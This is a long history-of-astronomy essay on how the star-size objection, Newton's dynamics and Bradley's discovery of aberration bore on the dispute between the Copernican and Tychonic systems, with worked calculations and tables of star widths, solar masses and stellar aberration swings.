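Galileo thought Tycho should have noticed his error even without a telescope, because a star looks much smaller at twilight than in full darkness. In the *Dialogue*, Galileo gave sizes of no more than 5 arcseconds for a first-magnitude star and five sixths of an arcsecond for a sixth-magnitude star, the faintest the eye can see (quoted in Graney and Grayson 2010, *On the telescopic disks of stars*).

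These sizes were still too large for stars like the Sun. A Sun-sized star that looks 5 arcseconds wide is about 384 AU away and has an annual parallax of about 9 arcminutes, which Tycho could not have missed. But to keep the parallax below 30 arcseconds, as Tycho's observations required, the star needs to be just 18 times as wide as the Sun. For a sixth-magnitude star the factor is three. Smaller disks therefore removed most of the absurdity, unless astronomers could show that the parallax was smaller than Tycho's limit.

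The German astronomer Simon Marius drew the opposite conclusion to Galileo. In 1614 he reported that the brighter stars looked round through his telescope, and took this as evidence that they were too near for the Copernican system. Graney (2009), in *How Marius Was Right and Galileo Was Wrong*, defends him, but concedes that a visible disk alone does not prove that a star is near, since the star could be very large and very far away.

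Locher gave a more general argument in the same year. A star has a perceptible width compared with the whole sky, but in the Copernican system the Earth's orbit does not, so every visible star must be larger than the orbit. Strictly, this holds only if an astronomer can detect a yearly shift as small as the star's disk, although Graney, in *The Telescope Speaks for Tycho*, says that it holds however small the disk is. An astronomer who can measure a disk of 5 arcseconds but would miss a shift of 60 arcseconds can conclude only that the star is at least a twelfth as wide as the orbit.

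### Riccioli's case in 1651

Riccioli tried to supply both measurements in the *Almagestum Novum*. He published a table of the telescopic widths of 21 stars, which he found by comparing their disks with those of Jupiter and Saturn. He described his procedure in full so that unbiased observers with a good telescope could repeat it. He measured Sirius at 18 arcseconds, second-magnitude stars at 7 to 12, and fourth-magnitude stars at 6.

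He also thought that telescopes would reveal an annual parallax as small as 10 arcseconds. Since nobody had seen one, Sirius had to be at least 18 ÷ 20 = 0.9 times as wide as the Earth's orbit, and the faintest star in his table at least 0.22 times as wide. Graney notes that at the most extreme distances Copernicans had proposed, a single star could be larger than Tycho's entire universe.

| Figures | Star | Apparent width (arcseconds) | Annual parallax (arcseconds) | Width in Earth orbits | Width in Suns |
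|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tycho | Third magnitude | 60 | Under 30 | Over 1 | Over 215 |
| Tycho | Faintest visible | 20 | Under 30 | Over 0.33 | Over 70 |
| Riccioli | Sirius | 18 | Under 10 | Over 0.9 | Over 190 |
| Modern | Sirius | 0.006 | 0.38 | 0.008 | 1.7 |

The modern row shows that Riccioli correctly put the parallax of Sirius under 10 arcseconds, but his figure for the width of its disk was about 3,000 times too large.

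Of the 126 arguments Riccioli considered, 49 for the Earth's motion and 77 against, he relied on this one most. He thought opponents of the Earth's motion had a valid answer to all 49. According to Graney's *Giovanni Battista Riccioli's Seventy-Seven Arguments Against the Motion of the Earth* (2010), he marked only a handful of the 77 as decisive. Besides the stars, these concerned the simplicity of motions and the paths of cannonballs and falling bodies.

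Later writers often missed this distinction. The *Encyclopaedia Britannica* of 1824 accused Riccioli of judging the evidence by the number of arguments instead of their weight. In 1870 the French writer Louis Figuier mocked him for asking whether birds would dare to take off from a moving Earth. Riccioli's list does include the birds, but it also gives the Copernican answer that they share the Earth's motion.

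### Why the stars showed disks

Because light is a wave, it spreads slightly when it passes through the opening of a telescope. This spreading, called diffraction, turns the image of even a single point into a bright central spot surrounded by faint rings. A smaller opening produces a wider spot. The English astronomer George Biddell Airy calculated the pattern in 1835. According to his results, as given by Graney and Grayson, when the opening has a radius of *a* inches, the light falls to half its central brightness at 1.17 ÷ *a* arcseconds from the centre, to a tenth at 1.97 ÷ *a*, and to zero at 2.76 ÷ *a*, in the first dark ring.

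The pattern has the same proportions for every star, but only the middle of a faint star's spot is bright enough to see. With a bright star, the eye can also see the dimmer light farther out, so the disk looks wider. Seventeenth-century observers naturally concluded that brighter stars really were wider or nearer.

Galileo's telescope had an opening about 30 millimetres across, so *a* is about 0.59 inches. If the eye sees a faint star only down to half its central brightness, the disk is 2 × 1.17 ÷ 0.59 = 4.0 arcseconds wide. If it sees a bright star down to a tenth, the disk is 6.7 arcseconds wide. In 1617 Galileo noted widths of 6 and 4 arcseconds for the two stars of Mizar, a double star in the Great Bear. Airy's cut-offs of a half and a tenth are only illustrations, but Galileo's disks were about the size that diffraction produces, so he need not have imagined them.

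Riccioli's measurement of 18 arcseconds for Sirius is harder to explain. The central spot cannot reach beyond the first dark ring, so a spot that wide requires a telescope opening less than about 16 millimetres across. If his opening was larger, he either overestimated the disk or included some surrounding glare.

### How astronomers discovered the error

The English astronomer Jeremiah Horrocks found the first good evidence in 1637, when he watched the Moon pass in front of the Pleiades. The Moon moves across the sky by about half an arcsecond each second, so a star 4 arcseconds wide should take seven or eight seconds to disappear, but the stars vanished instantly. Nobody published his observation until about ten years after Riccioli's book.

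In 1659 the Dutch astronomer Christiaan Huygens put a smoked glass in his telescope, found that the stars looked smaller, and concluded that they were only points. John Flamsteed, later England's first Astronomer Royal, objected that the soot let through only thin rays, which made a real disk look smaller. Huygens was right about the stars, but Flamsteed's objection was reasonable, because nobody could yet explain why darkening an image should shrink it. Airy's theory explains it, since dimming the whole spot leaves less of it bright enough to see.

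As late as 1717 Jacques Cassini, whose father had tested Kepler's theory in Bologna, narrowed his telescope's opening to an inch and a half, measured Sirius as 5 arcseconds wide, and took this for the star's real width. Edmond Halley replied in 1720 that the disk might be an "Optick Fallacy" caused by the small opening. Like Horrocks, he cited what happens when the Moon passes in front of stars. The bright stars Aldebaran and Spica disappear instantly and reappear at full brightness, which they could not do if they were 4 arcseconds wide.

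William Herschel used double stars for a different test. Higher magnification should enlarge real disks and the gap between them in the same proportion. In one pair in the constellation Lyra, the gap was about one and a half times the width of a star's disk at a magnification of 227, but two and a half times at 2,010. The disks had grown less than the gap, so they could not be real. In 1805 he also reported that Arcturus's disk appeared to shrink as haze thickened in front of it.

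Herschel's son John knew in 1828 that light waves could produce a disk with rings around it, but thought the wave theory could not explain why brighter stars had larger disks. Airy replied to him directly in the 1835 paper.

### Graney and Vanin on the strength of the argument

Graney argues that careful telescopic work in the early seventeenth century favoured a stationary Earth, and that Galileo supported Copernicus against his own data. His main evidence is the double star Mizar. Galileo measured apparent diameters of 6 arcseconds for the brighter star and 4 for the fainter. If both were as large as the Sun, they would be 300 and 450 AU away. On a moving Earth, they should shift relative to each other over the year by several arcminutes, much more than the 15 arcseconds between them, but nobody saw such a shift.

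Vanin replies that Galileo took it only as a working assumption that the stars were the Sun's size, and never published the calculation. The two stars could also be companions at the same distance, and in fact they are. This is a good answer, because the missing shift is as much evidence against the assumption about sizes as against the Earth's motion.

Vanin also says that Graney mistakes Galileo's upper limits for measurements. Galileo did write in the *Dialogue* that the brightest stars are "no more than" 5 arcseconds wide, which partly supports Vanin. But Galileo recorded definite widths in his notes on Mizar, and in 1624 he told Ingoli that a good telescope shows an average star to be a tenth as wide as Jupiter. Vanin is less convincing when he says that Galileo's telescope should have shown a diffraction disk 3 arcseconds wide, not 10 as Graney claims. By Airy's formula, the first dark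 ring in a 30-millimetre telescope is 9.4 arcseconds wide.

Vanin's objections to Riccioli are stronger. Riccioli's star disks were on average about twice as wide as Galileo's, although Riccioli had better telescopes. In 1633 the Dutch astronomer Martinus Hortensius had published star widths of only 2 to 10 arcseconds. Vanin also doubts that anyone in 1651 could have ruled out a parallax as small as 10 arcseconds, because astronomers did not attach telescopes to their large angle-measuring instruments until about 1660. Before then they could hardly improve on Tycho's limit. If the limit is 30 arcseconds, Sirius would be at least 0.3 times as wide as the Earth's orbit by Riccioli's own figure, and Hortensius's stars would need to be only 7 to 36 times as wide as the Sun.

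Tycho's argument was therefore strongest before the telescope, when astronomers generally accepted the naked-eye sizes. In 1651 a Copernican who believed the stars' telescopic disks were real still had to accept that every star was several times as wide as the Sun, and Riccioli could fairly count that against heliocentrism. But Riccioli's measurements did not show that the stars would have to be comparable in size to the Earth's orbit.

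## How Newton's dynamics broke the tie (1684 to 1759)

Better orbits and the telescope had left the Copernican and Tychonic systems tied. Isaac Newton broke the tie by working out what forces each system required. Kepler had tried this too, but he had designed his force to fit the orbits. Newton started from general laws of motion, which also applied to pendulums and falling stones, and used them to infer the forces from the motions.

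The astronomer Edmond Halley and Robert Hooke had tried and failed to prove that the planets would move in ellipses if the Sun's pull weakened with the square of the distance. According to Smeenk and Schliesser's *Newton's Principia*, the architect Christopher Wren had offered a book worth forty shillings for a proof. Halley took the problem to Newton in the summer of 1684, and in November Newton sent a nine-page answer, *De motu* (*On Motion*). Over the next three years Newton expanded it into the *Principia*, which he published in 1687 and revised in 1713 and 1726.

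### Evidence that both sides accepted

Book 3 of Newton's *Philosophiae Naturalis Principia Mathematica* applies the theory to the planets. It opens with a list of "phenomena", regularities that followers of Copernicus and Tycho could both accept. Newton states the harmonic law for the five planets and "either of the sun around the earth or the earth around the sun", and explains that the orbits have the same periods and sizes in both cases. He takes his distances from Kepler and from Ismaël Boulliau, a French astronomer who dismissed Kepler's physics, and both sets fit the law to within half a per cent.

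Newton also lists the phenomenon that the planets sweep out equal areas in equal times around the Sun but not around the Earth. This also holds in both systems, because the line from the Sun to each planet is the same in both. The phases of Venus and Mercury are evidence against Ptolemy's system, but nothing on the list shows whether the Earth moves. The list does not include elliptical orbits. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Newton presented all his phenomena as close approximations and designed his arguments to work with approximate premises.

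### From the motions to the forces

Newton proved that a body sweeps out equal areas around a fixed point exactly when the force on it always points towards that point. With no force, the body covers equal distances along a straight line in equal times, so the triangles it sweeps out have equal bases and the same height, and so equal areas. A sudden tug towards the point shifts the body's next position parallel to the line between the body and the point. That line is one side of the next triangle, and the shift does not change the triangle's height above it, so the area stays the same. A tug in any other direction would change the area. The planets sweep out equal areas around the Sun, and the Moon does so around the Earth, so the force on the planets points towards the Sun and the force on the Moon points towards the Earth.

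The harmonic law shows how the force weakens with distance. A body circling at a distance *r* with a period *P* accelerates towards the centre in proportion to *r* ÷ *P*². Under the harmonic law, *P*² is proportional to *r*³, so the acceleration is proportional to 1 ÷ *r*². Jupiter, for example, is 5.20 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is and has a period of 11.86 years. Its acceleration is 5.20 ÷ 11.86², or about 1/27, of the Earth's, which matches 1 ÷ 5.20².

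The orbits are not quite circles, so Newton added a more sensitive test. If the force were not an exact inverse square, the long axis of each orbit would turn a little with every circuit. For a nearly circular orbit he found that

*n* = (180 ÷ *θ*)² − 3

Here the force varies as the distance to the power *n*, and *θ* is the angle in degrees between the planet's farthest and nearest points. If the orbit's axis stays still, *θ* is exactly 180 and *n* is −2. Astronomers saw almost no turning in the planets' orbits, even though a small turn would add up over many circuits.

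Newton then compared the force on the Moon with ordinary gravity. In one minute, the Moon's path bends away from a straight line by about 15 Paris feet and an inch (4.9 metres). The Moon is about 60 Earth radii away, so an inverse-square pull would be 60 × 60 = 3,600 times as strong at the Earth's surface. But a falling body covers only 1/3,600 as much distance in a second as in a minute, so the two factors cancel and a stone should fall the same distance in its first second. Huygens had already found this value from pendulums, and the two results given in *The Mathematical Principles*, Andrew Motte's English translation of the third edition, agree to within a twelfth of an inch. Newton concluded that the force on the Moon is gravity, because if it were a separate force, both would act on a stone and it would fall twice as far.

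The agreement was partly luck. Most of the distances Newton listed for the Moon were between 59 and 60½ Earth radii. Tycho's was only 56½, but Newton raised it to about 60½ by correcting Tycho's table for the bending of light in the atmosphere. Using 60½ instead of 60 makes the predicted fall 2.5 per cent longer. Newton had also corrected for the Sun's pull on the Moon, but by twice the right amount. But the argument did not need such precision, because the alternative was wrong by a factor of two.

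Newton told his readers that this calculation assumed the Earth was at rest, so a follower of Tycho could agree with everything up to this point.

### Comparing the masses of the Sun and the planets

The ratio *r*³ ÷ *P*² is the same for every body circling the same centre. Once Newton had argued that gravity is proportional to mass, he could use this ratio to compare the masses of bodies that have something circling them. For the Sun he used the orbit of Venus, which both sides agreed was centred on the Sun. The Sun's ratio is 1 when *r* is in AU and *P* is in years.

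For Jupiter he used its outermost known moon, which has a period of 16.69 days, or 0.0457 years. Seen from the Sun, this moon gets at most 8 arcminutes 16 arcseconds from Jupiter, which at Jupiter's distance is 0.01251 AU. The value for Jupiter is therefore 0.01251³ ÷ 0.0457², or 1/1,067, so the Sun is 1,067 times as massive as Jupiter. He calculated that the Sun is 3,021 times as massive as Saturn.

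The Earth's mass was harder to calculate. Astronomers knew the Moon's distance in Earth radii, but Newton needed it in AU, and the conversion depends on the Sun's parallax. The calculated mass is proportional to the cube of the parallax, so any error in the parallax is magnified. Newton revised his value for the parallax, and his figure for the Earth's mass changed with it.

| Source | Sun's mass in Earths | Solar parallax that gives this mass (arcseconds) |
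|---|---|---|
| First edition, 1687 | 28,700 | 20 |
| Second edition, 1713 | 227,512 | 10 |
| Third edition, 1726 | 169,282 | 11 |
| Modern | 333,000 | 8.8 |

Between 1687 and 1713 Newton halved his value for the solar parallax, which cut his estimate of the Earth's mass relative to the Sun's to an eighth. His 1726 estimate seems to contain a slip. The parallax he said he was using, 10.5 arcseconds, makes the Sun about 196,000 times as massive as the Earth, and the weights he listed for bodies at the surfaces of the Sun and the Earth imply a ratio of about 193,000.

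The Moon has no satellite, so Newton estimated its pull from the heights of the tides. In the first edition he put its force on the seas at 6⅓ times the Sun's, and in the second he reduced this to about 4½ times, which was still more than twice the correct value. He had no masses for Mercury, Venus or Mars.

### Why the Sun and the Moon cannot both circle the Earth

In Tycho's system two bodies circle the Earth. If the Earth's gravity holds them both, *r*³ ÷ *P*² must be the same for the Sun as for the Moon. The Sun is 389 times as far away as the Moon and takes 13.37 times as long to go round:

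389³ ÷ 13.37² = 58.9 million ÷ 179 = about 330,000

The harmonic law therefore fails by a factor of about 330,000. If the Earth's gravity alone held the Sun in orbit, the Sun would take more than 570 years to complete one circuit.

This factor is also roughly the ratio of the Sun's mass to the Earth's. For the Earth and the Sun to go round each other in a year at that distance, something must pull 330,000 times as hard as the Earth does. The orbit of Venus shows that the Sun pulls that hard. If the Earth circles the Sun, no further force is needed, and the Earth's period fits the harmonic law for the same reason that every planet's does. Kepler had noticed the fit but could explain it only with a force he invented.

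Newton's case for heliocentrism would have looked much weaker with Tycho's figure for the Sun's parallax, which makes the Sun only about 39 times as massive as the Earth.

### The centre of gravity and the Copernican scholium

The two sides had disagreed about whether the Sun or the Earth was at rest at the centre, and Newton answered that neither was. By his third law of motion, two bodies pull on each other with equal and opposite forces, so the more massive one accelerates less. Their common centre of mass, the barycentre, does not accelerate unless an outside force acts on the pair. The two bodies circle the barycentre at distances inversely proportional to their masses.

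In Book 3 Newton states as a hypothesis that the centre of the world is at rest, and remarks that everyone accepts this, although some put the Earth there and others the Sun. He concludes in Proposition 11 that the resting point must be the barycentre of the whole system, and in Proposition 12 that the Sun is always moving but never gets far from that point.

In modern figures, the Sun is 1,047 times as massive as Jupiter, which is 778 million kilometres away. Their barycentre is 778 million ÷ 1,048, or about 742,000 kilometres, from the Sun's centre, which puts it just outside the Sun's radius of 696,000 kilometres. The barycentre of the Sun and the Earth is 149.6 million ÷ 333,000, or about 450 kilometres, from the Sun's centre. Newton calculated that even if all the planets lined up on one side of the Sun, the barycentre of the whole system would be scarcely one solar diameter from the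 Sun's centre. The Earth, which Tycho held to be at rest, is more than a hundred solar diameters from that barycentre.

Newton had reached this conclusion long before he finished the *Principia*. Soon after sending off *De motu*, he added a paragraph that historians call the Copernican scholium. In it he argued that the planets' common centre of gravity is the proper point of rest for the system, and that this point is always in the Sun or very near it. He wrote, "Thence indeed the Copernican system is proved a priori". He did not yet have the law of universal gravitation. According to the notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he needed only the relative strengths of the pulls towards the Sun and the planets, which he could get from *r*³ ÷ *P*².

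In the same paragraph, Newton wrote that because the Sun moves and the planets pull on one another, the planets "neither move exactly in ellipses nor revolve twice in the same orbit". He thought that calculating all these motions exactly was probably beyond human ability. The scholium remained unpublished until 1893, so his contemporaries never saw this short version of the argument.

In Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, a reviewer of William Harper's book on Newton's method denies that motion relative to the barycentre can settle the old dispute. People in the seventeenth century wanted to know which body truly moves, and the barycentre itself might be moving. Newton could not exclude this by observation because, by Corollary V to his laws, the motions within a system look the same whether the system is at rest or moving steadily in a straight line. In the *System of the World*, an earlier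 version of Book 3, he simply called such a motion hard to admit.

The choice between Copernicus and Tycho does not depend on whether anything is at absolute rest. An inertial frame is one in which a body free of forces moves in a straight line at constant speed. In every such frame, the pull between the Earth and the Sun accelerates the Earth about 333,000 times as much as the Sun. This remains true if the whole system drifts through space at a constant velocity.

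### Saving a resting Earth with an extra force

Newton's laws leave a follower of Tycho one way to defend a stationary Earth. According to Corollary VI, if every body in a system receives the same acceleration in the same direction, the bodies move relative to one another as they would without it.

Newton used this to explain why Jupiter keeps its moons while the Sun pulls on all of them. The Sun gives Jupiter and its moons almost the same acceleration, so the moons circle Jupiter almost as if the Sun were not there. He calculated that if the Sun's pull per unit mass on a moon differed from its pull per unit mass on Jupiter by just one part in a thousand, the moon's orbit would be visibly off centre, by about a fifth of the outermost moon's distance from Jupiter.

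The same corollary lets us treat the Earth as stationary. The Earth accelerates towards the Sun at about 5.9 millimetres per second per second. If every body in the solar system also receives an equal acceleration in the opposite direction, the Earth's two accelerations cancel. The Sun then accelerates towards the Earth and circles it once a year, and the planets go along with it. All the relative positions stay the same, so no observation of the Sun, the Moon or the planets can reveal the extra acceleration. Boscovich used the same idea in his moving space of 1747.

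But this acceleration would need a very strange force. The force on the Sun must be about 333,000 times as strong as the gravity between the Sun and the Earth to swing the Sun around the Earth. It must act on every body in proportion to its mass, without weakening with distance, and its direction must turn through a full circle every year. It must also wobble slightly each month, because the Earth and the Moon circle their common centre of mass.

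No body produces this force, and none undergoes a reaction to it. This matters, Smeenk and Schliesser explain, because Newton's first two laws can be used to calculate the size and direction of a force from a motion even when the force is only apparent. For example, a ball rolling on a turning carousel seems to swerve as if pushed sideways, though nothing pushes it. The third law excludes such cases because it requires a real force to be an interaction between two bodies.

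So, by Corollary VI, observations of relative motion can't distinguish the two systems. In the Copernican system, the force comes from the Sun and follows the same rule for every planet. The Tychonic system needs an extra force that has no source and exactly cancels whatever acceleration the Earth would otherwise have. This is a strong reason to prefer the moving Earth, but only for someone who accepts that real forces come from bodies.

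### Cotes's invisible hand

Roger Cotes, who edited the second edition of the *Principia*, doubted one step of Newton's argument. Newton had shown that the planets accelerate towards the Sun, and he used the third law to conclude that they pull on the Sun in return. Cotes objected that the third law does not determine which body the reaction acts on. If an invisible hand were holding a planet in its orbit, the reaction would act on the hand, not the Sun. Newton was therefore assuming, without proof, that the Sun and the planet act directly on each other.

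This was a serious alternative in 1713, because many astronomers on the Continent believed that a swirling fluid carried the planets. The German philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz had published such a theory in 1689, which also included an inverse-square pull. Huygens accepted Newton's view that gravity reaches the Moon and that the same sort of force holds the planets in their orbits. But he saw no need for whole bodies to attract one another, and he thought no mechanical principle could explain an attraction between all their small parts.

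If the Sun pulled on the Earth without being pulled back, their shared centre of mass would accelerate with no outside force. This argument rules out a one-way pull if the two bodies are alone, but an unseen fluid could take up the reaction instead. Newton argued separately against the fluid by pointing to comets, which cross the planets' paths at all angles, sometimes in the opposite direction, without seeming to slow down. This argument persuaded Huygens to give up Descartes's whirlpools, although he still wanted a mechanical cause for gravity.

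Smeenk and Schliesser think Newton's assumption was plausible, since the force on a planet points toward the Sun and depends on the planet's distance from it. But they agree with Cotes that Newton had not derived the assumption from the phenomena, because all his evidence for the third law came from bodies in contact.

The objection is a bigger problem for Newton's claim that the Sun moves slightly than for his claim that the Earth moves a great deal. If the hand holds the Earth in its orbit and no reaction acts on the Sun, the Sun stays still and the Earth circles it, as Copernicus said. A follower of Tycho could say that the hand moves the Sun instead, but it would then have to carry all the planets too, which again requires the extra force of Corollary VI.

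Astronomers could also test Newton's assumption. If all the planets attract one another, Jupiter should disturb Saturn. Newton calculated that when the two planets are closest, Jupiter's pull on Saturn is about 1/211 of the Sun's. That was too large to ignore, and irregularities in Saturn's motion already puzzled astronomers.

### The Moon's apogee

Newton's theory failed worst on the Moon. The Moon's apogee, the point of its orbit farthest from the Earth, moves forward by about three degrees each month and completes a circuit in about nine years. The angle from the farthest point to the nearest is therefore about 181.5 degrees, for which Newton's formula gives *n* = −2.016 instead of −2. Newton attributed the difference to the Sun's pull.

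When Newton calculated the effect of the Sun, however, he got only about half of the observed motion. In Proposition 3 of Book 3 he made up the difference by doubling the Sun's disturbing force, from 1/357 of the Earth's pull on the Moon to 1/179. He was not open about this, and few readers noticed. His results for other irregularities were much better. He came within 2 per cent for the slow turning of the line where the Moon's orbit crosses the plane of the ecliptic. But if the force on the Moon did not really follow an inverse-square law, his case for identifying it with gravity was in doubt, and so was everything he had built on it.

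Clairaut, a French mathematician, found the same factor of two in the 1740s. He first suggested adding to the law of gravity a small term that weakens with the fourth power of the distance, but this term would have been very large near the Earth. By Newton's formula, supplying the missing half of the motion would require an extra force of about 0.4 per cent of the inverse-square force at the Moon's distance. That percentage would be 3,600 times larger at the Earth's surface, making gravity there about 16 times as strong as the comparison with the Moon allows.

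Clairaut then carried his calculation further and found that he did not need the extra term. The earlier approximations had left out effects of the Sun's pull that were about as large as those they included. Once he included these, an exact inverse-square law gave the full motion of the apogee. By the early 1750s, work of this kind had produced the first really successful account of the Moon's motion.

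### The return of Halley's comet

The second edition of the *Principia* pointed out that the comets of 1607 and 1682 had followed nearly the same path, and suggested that they were one comet returning about every 75 years. Earlier intervals seemed to vary from about 73 to 77 years. Clairaut explained the variation by the pulls of Jupiter and Saturn, and calculated how they would change the date of the next return. The comet came back in 1759 within a month of his prediction, an error of about one part in 900 of the period. Some astronomers still wondered whether a thin fluid in space accounted for the discrepancy.

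The prediction supported Newton's claim that the planets attract other bodies, but it could not fully answer Cotes's objection, because a comet is too light to move Jupiter noticeably. Jupiter and Saturn were a better test, since each is massive enough to disturb the other. Newton expected their main irregularity to repeat about every 19 years, the interval between their conjunctions. By the early 1720s observers knew the real period was much longer, and in 1759 nobody had yet shown that gravity could explain it.

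## How Bradley found aberration while looking for parallax (1725 to 1729)

Newton's argument for a moving Earth depended on his physics, so a follower of Tycho who rejected the physics could reject the argument too. Gualandi and Bònoli write in *Eustachio Manfredi e la prima conferma osservativa della teoria dell'aberrazione annua* that astronomers of the early eighteenth century thought only the annual parallax of a star could finally establish the heliocentric system. In December 1725 Samuel Molyneux and James Bradley began looking for parallax from Molyneux's house at Kew, near London. They didn't find it, but they found another yearly motion of the stars, which Bradley traced to the Earth's velocity.

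### The telescopes at Kew and Wanstead

In *A Letter from the Reverend Mr. James Bradley*, Bradley told Edmond Halley that he and Samuel Molyneux had hoped to confirm a parallax Robert Hooke claimed to have measured. They therefore observed the same star as Hooke, Gamma Draconis, with an instrument of nearly the same design as his.

The star suited the purpose because it passes almost directly overhead in London. The atmosphere bends starlight least when it comes from overhead, as *From Drag to Invariance* (2025) points out. Gamma Draconis is also about 75 degrees from the ecliptic and almost due north of the Sun's place in December, so nearly all of its parallax would appear as north-south movement. An observer could detect that movement by measuring how far from the overhead point the star passed.

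George Graham, a London instrument maker, was largely responsible for the accuracy of Molyneux's telescope. It was 24½ feet (7.5 metres) long and pointed almost straight up, and the observers checked its position with a plumb line. They could tilt it by only seven or eight arcminutes. Tilting a tube of that length by one arcsecond moves its end by less than 0.04 millimetres.

### A swing in the wrong months

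If the Earth orbits the Sun, parallax should shift each star slightly towards the Sun's side of the sky. Gamma Draconis should therefore be farthest south in December and farthest north in June. Molyneux and Bradley observed it on 3, 5, 11 and 12 December and saw no real change, as they expected so close to its southernmost point. Bradley observed it again on 17 December, mostly out of curiosity, and found it a little farther south. On 20 December it was farther south still, although any parallax should have been about to move it north.

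The star kept moving south until early March 1726, when it was 20 arcseconds south of its December position. It then turned back, passed its December position in June, and reached its northern limit in September, 39 arcseconds north of its place in March. By December it was back where it had started, apart from the small change due to precession, the slow turning of the Earth's axis. The motion took exactly a year, but it ran three months behind the motion parallax would cause.

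### The explanations Bradley dropped

Bradley and Molyneux first suspected an error in their observations, then a fault in the instrument. Repeated trials convinced them that the instrument was sound, and the star's return to its original position after a year confirmed it.

They next considered nutation, a nodding of the Earth's axis. If the axis nodded towards Gamma Draconis, it would nod away from a star on the opposite side of the pole, and both stars would shift by the same amount. Bradley checked this with a faint star now called 35 Camelopardalis, which is almost opposite Gamma Draconis and about as far from the pole. The star moved in the opposite direction to Gamma Draconis, as nutation required, but only about half as far.

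The telescope at Kew could reach very few other stars, so Bradley set up another at Wanstead in August 1727 with Graham's help. It was only 12½ feet long, but it could swing 6¼ degrees to either side of the overhead point, which brought more than 200 catalogued stars within reach. Bradley trusted its position to within half an arcsecond. At least twelve of the stars were bright enough to see in daylight, so he could follow them all year.

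After a few months he noticed that stars were farthest south at the time of year when they crossed overhead at about six in the morning, and farthest north when they crossed at about six in the evening. He later found that these times were not exact. The pattern arose because each star shifted towards the point in the sky that the Earth was heading for, which is roughly due south at six in the morning and below the northern horizon at six in the evening.

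Bradley didn't see this at once. He put off looking for a cause until he had a full year of observations. He then considered whether the plumb line changed direction over the year, but that explanation failed too, as did refraction, the bending of light by the air. William Whewell, a nineteenth-century historian of science, adds that Bradley and Molyneux had briefly considered a yearly change in the shape of the atmosphere.

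MacTutor, a history of mathematics site at the University of St Andrews, repeats the story that the answer came to Bradley in a boat on the Thames, when he noticed that the vane on the mast changed direction whenever the boat turned, although the wind stayed the same. Bradley does not mention the boat in his letter. He writes only that he "at last" guessed that the cause was the motion of light combined with the Earth's motion.

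### Why a moving telescope has to lean

Suppose a star is directly overhead and the Earth is moving sideways. While the star's light travels down an upright telescope, the telescope moves sideways, so the light lands behind the centre of the eyepiece. To keep the light in the middle of the tube all the way down, the observer has to tilt the top of the telescope in the direction of motion. The star therefore appears ahead of its true place.

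In the telescope at Kew, light takes about 25 billionths of a second to travel the 7.5 metres from top to bottom. The Earth, at 29.8 kilometres a second, moves 0.74 millimetres in that time, so the top of the telescope must lean forward by 0.74 millimetres. The length of the tube does not affect the angle, because a longer tube gives the Earth proportionally more time to move. The angle depends only on the Earth's speed *v* and the speed of light *c*:

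tilt = *v* ÷ *c* = 29.8 ÷ 299,792 = 0.0000994 radians = 20.5 arcseconds

If the star's direction makes an angle *θ* with the Earth's motion, the shift is (*v* ÷ *c*) × sin *θ*. It is largest at right angles and is zero for a star straight ahead or behind.

The Earth's direction of motion turns through a full circle in a year, and a star's apparent place shifts with it, by an amount that does not depend on the star's distance. A star at the pole of the ecliptic, 90 degrees from the Sun's path, traces a circle with a radius of 20.5 arcseconds. Stars between the pole and the ecliptic trace ellipses of the same length but narrower, and a star on the ecliptic moves back and forth along a line.

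This also explains the three-month difference from parallax. Parallax depends on the Earth's position, while aberration depends on its direction of motion, which on a circular orbit is always at a right angle to the line to the Sun. The Earth takes three months to turn through that angle.

Bradley measured only north-south movement, so he had to use each star's position to convert its movement into the width of the circle that a star at the pole of the ecliptic would trace. Gamma Draconis, 75 degrees from the ecliptic, should move by sin 75° = 0.97 of that width, and 35 Camelopardalis, about 28 degrees from the ecliptic, by only 0.47, which is why the second star had moved half as far.

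| Star | Observed yearly swing (arcseconds) | Implied width of circle at the ecliptic's pole (arcseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Gamma Draconis | 39 | 40.4 |
| Beta Draconis | 39 | 40.2 |
| Alkaid | 36 | 40.4 |
| Alpha Cassiopeiae | 34 | 40.8 |
| Tau Persei | 25 | 41 |
| Alpha Persei | 23 | 40.2 |
| 35 Camelopardalis | 19 | 40.2 |
| Capella | 16 | 40 |

The swings differ by more than a factor of two, but the circles they imply agree to within an arcsecond. Bright and faint stars gave the same value, although they were probably at very different distances. Bradley settled on 40.5 arcseconds. He then calculated where Gamma Draconis should have been throughout the year and compared the results with more than 70 observations. Only one was off by more than 2 arcseconds, and he had marked it as doubtful because of clouds. He admitted the agreement was so good that experienced observers might distrust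 it.

Some small changes remained that Bradley could not explain. He kept following them, and they turned out to be caused by nutation, which moves the stars by up to nine arcseconds over 18 years, according to *Astrometry during the past 2000 years* (2011). He had been right, though, to reject nutation as the cause of the yearly motion.

### How long sunlight takes to arrive

Bradley could turn his angle into a travel time without knowing the distance to the Sun. In a year the Earth covers the circumference of its orbit, which is 2π times its distance from the Sun. At the Earth's speed, covering that distance once would take a year divided by 2π, or 83,709 minutes. Light is faster by the ratio *c* ÷ *v*. Half of 40.5 arcseconds is 20.25, which makes *v* ÷ *c* equal to 0.0000982:

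83,709 × 0.0000982 = 8.22 minutes, or 8 minutes 13 seconds

The modern value is 8 minutes 19 seconds. Bradley thought his figure was probably good to within 5 or 10 seconds, and it was.

The Danish astronomer Ole Rømer had already estimated how long light takes to reach the Earth from the Sun. He used the eclipses of Jupiter's moons, which appear late when Jupiter is far from the Earth because the light has farther to travel. He got 11 minutes, and later astronomers using the same method got about 7. This delay is not evidence that the Earth moves, since the distance between the Earth and Jupiter varies in the same way in the Tychonic system. But it gave Bradley an independent check. If the Earth moves and light takes 7 to 11 minutes to arrive from the Sun, aberration has to shift the stars by 17 to 27 arcseconds, and Bradley measured a shift of 20.

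Rømer's finding that light has a finite speed supported Bradley's explanation of aberration, which in turn helped confirm the finding. *The History of Astrometry* (2012) notes that astronomers did not fully accept the finite speed of light until Bradley's measurement.

### A limit on parallax

After subtracting aberration, Bradley looked for parallax in what was left and found none. He was sure that the parallax of Gamma Draconis was under 2 arcseconds, and thought he would have noticed even 1 arcsecond. He concluded that the star was more than 400,000 times as far away as the Sun.

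That distance fits his limit only if the one arcsecond is the star's whole yearly shift. The annual parallax is half that shift, so it must be under 0.5 arcseconds, and the star must be more than 206,265 ÷ 0.5, or about 412,500, AU away. Modern measurements put the parallax of Gamma Draconis at 0.021 arcseconds, which was too small for Bradley to detect and means the star is nearly 10 million AU away.

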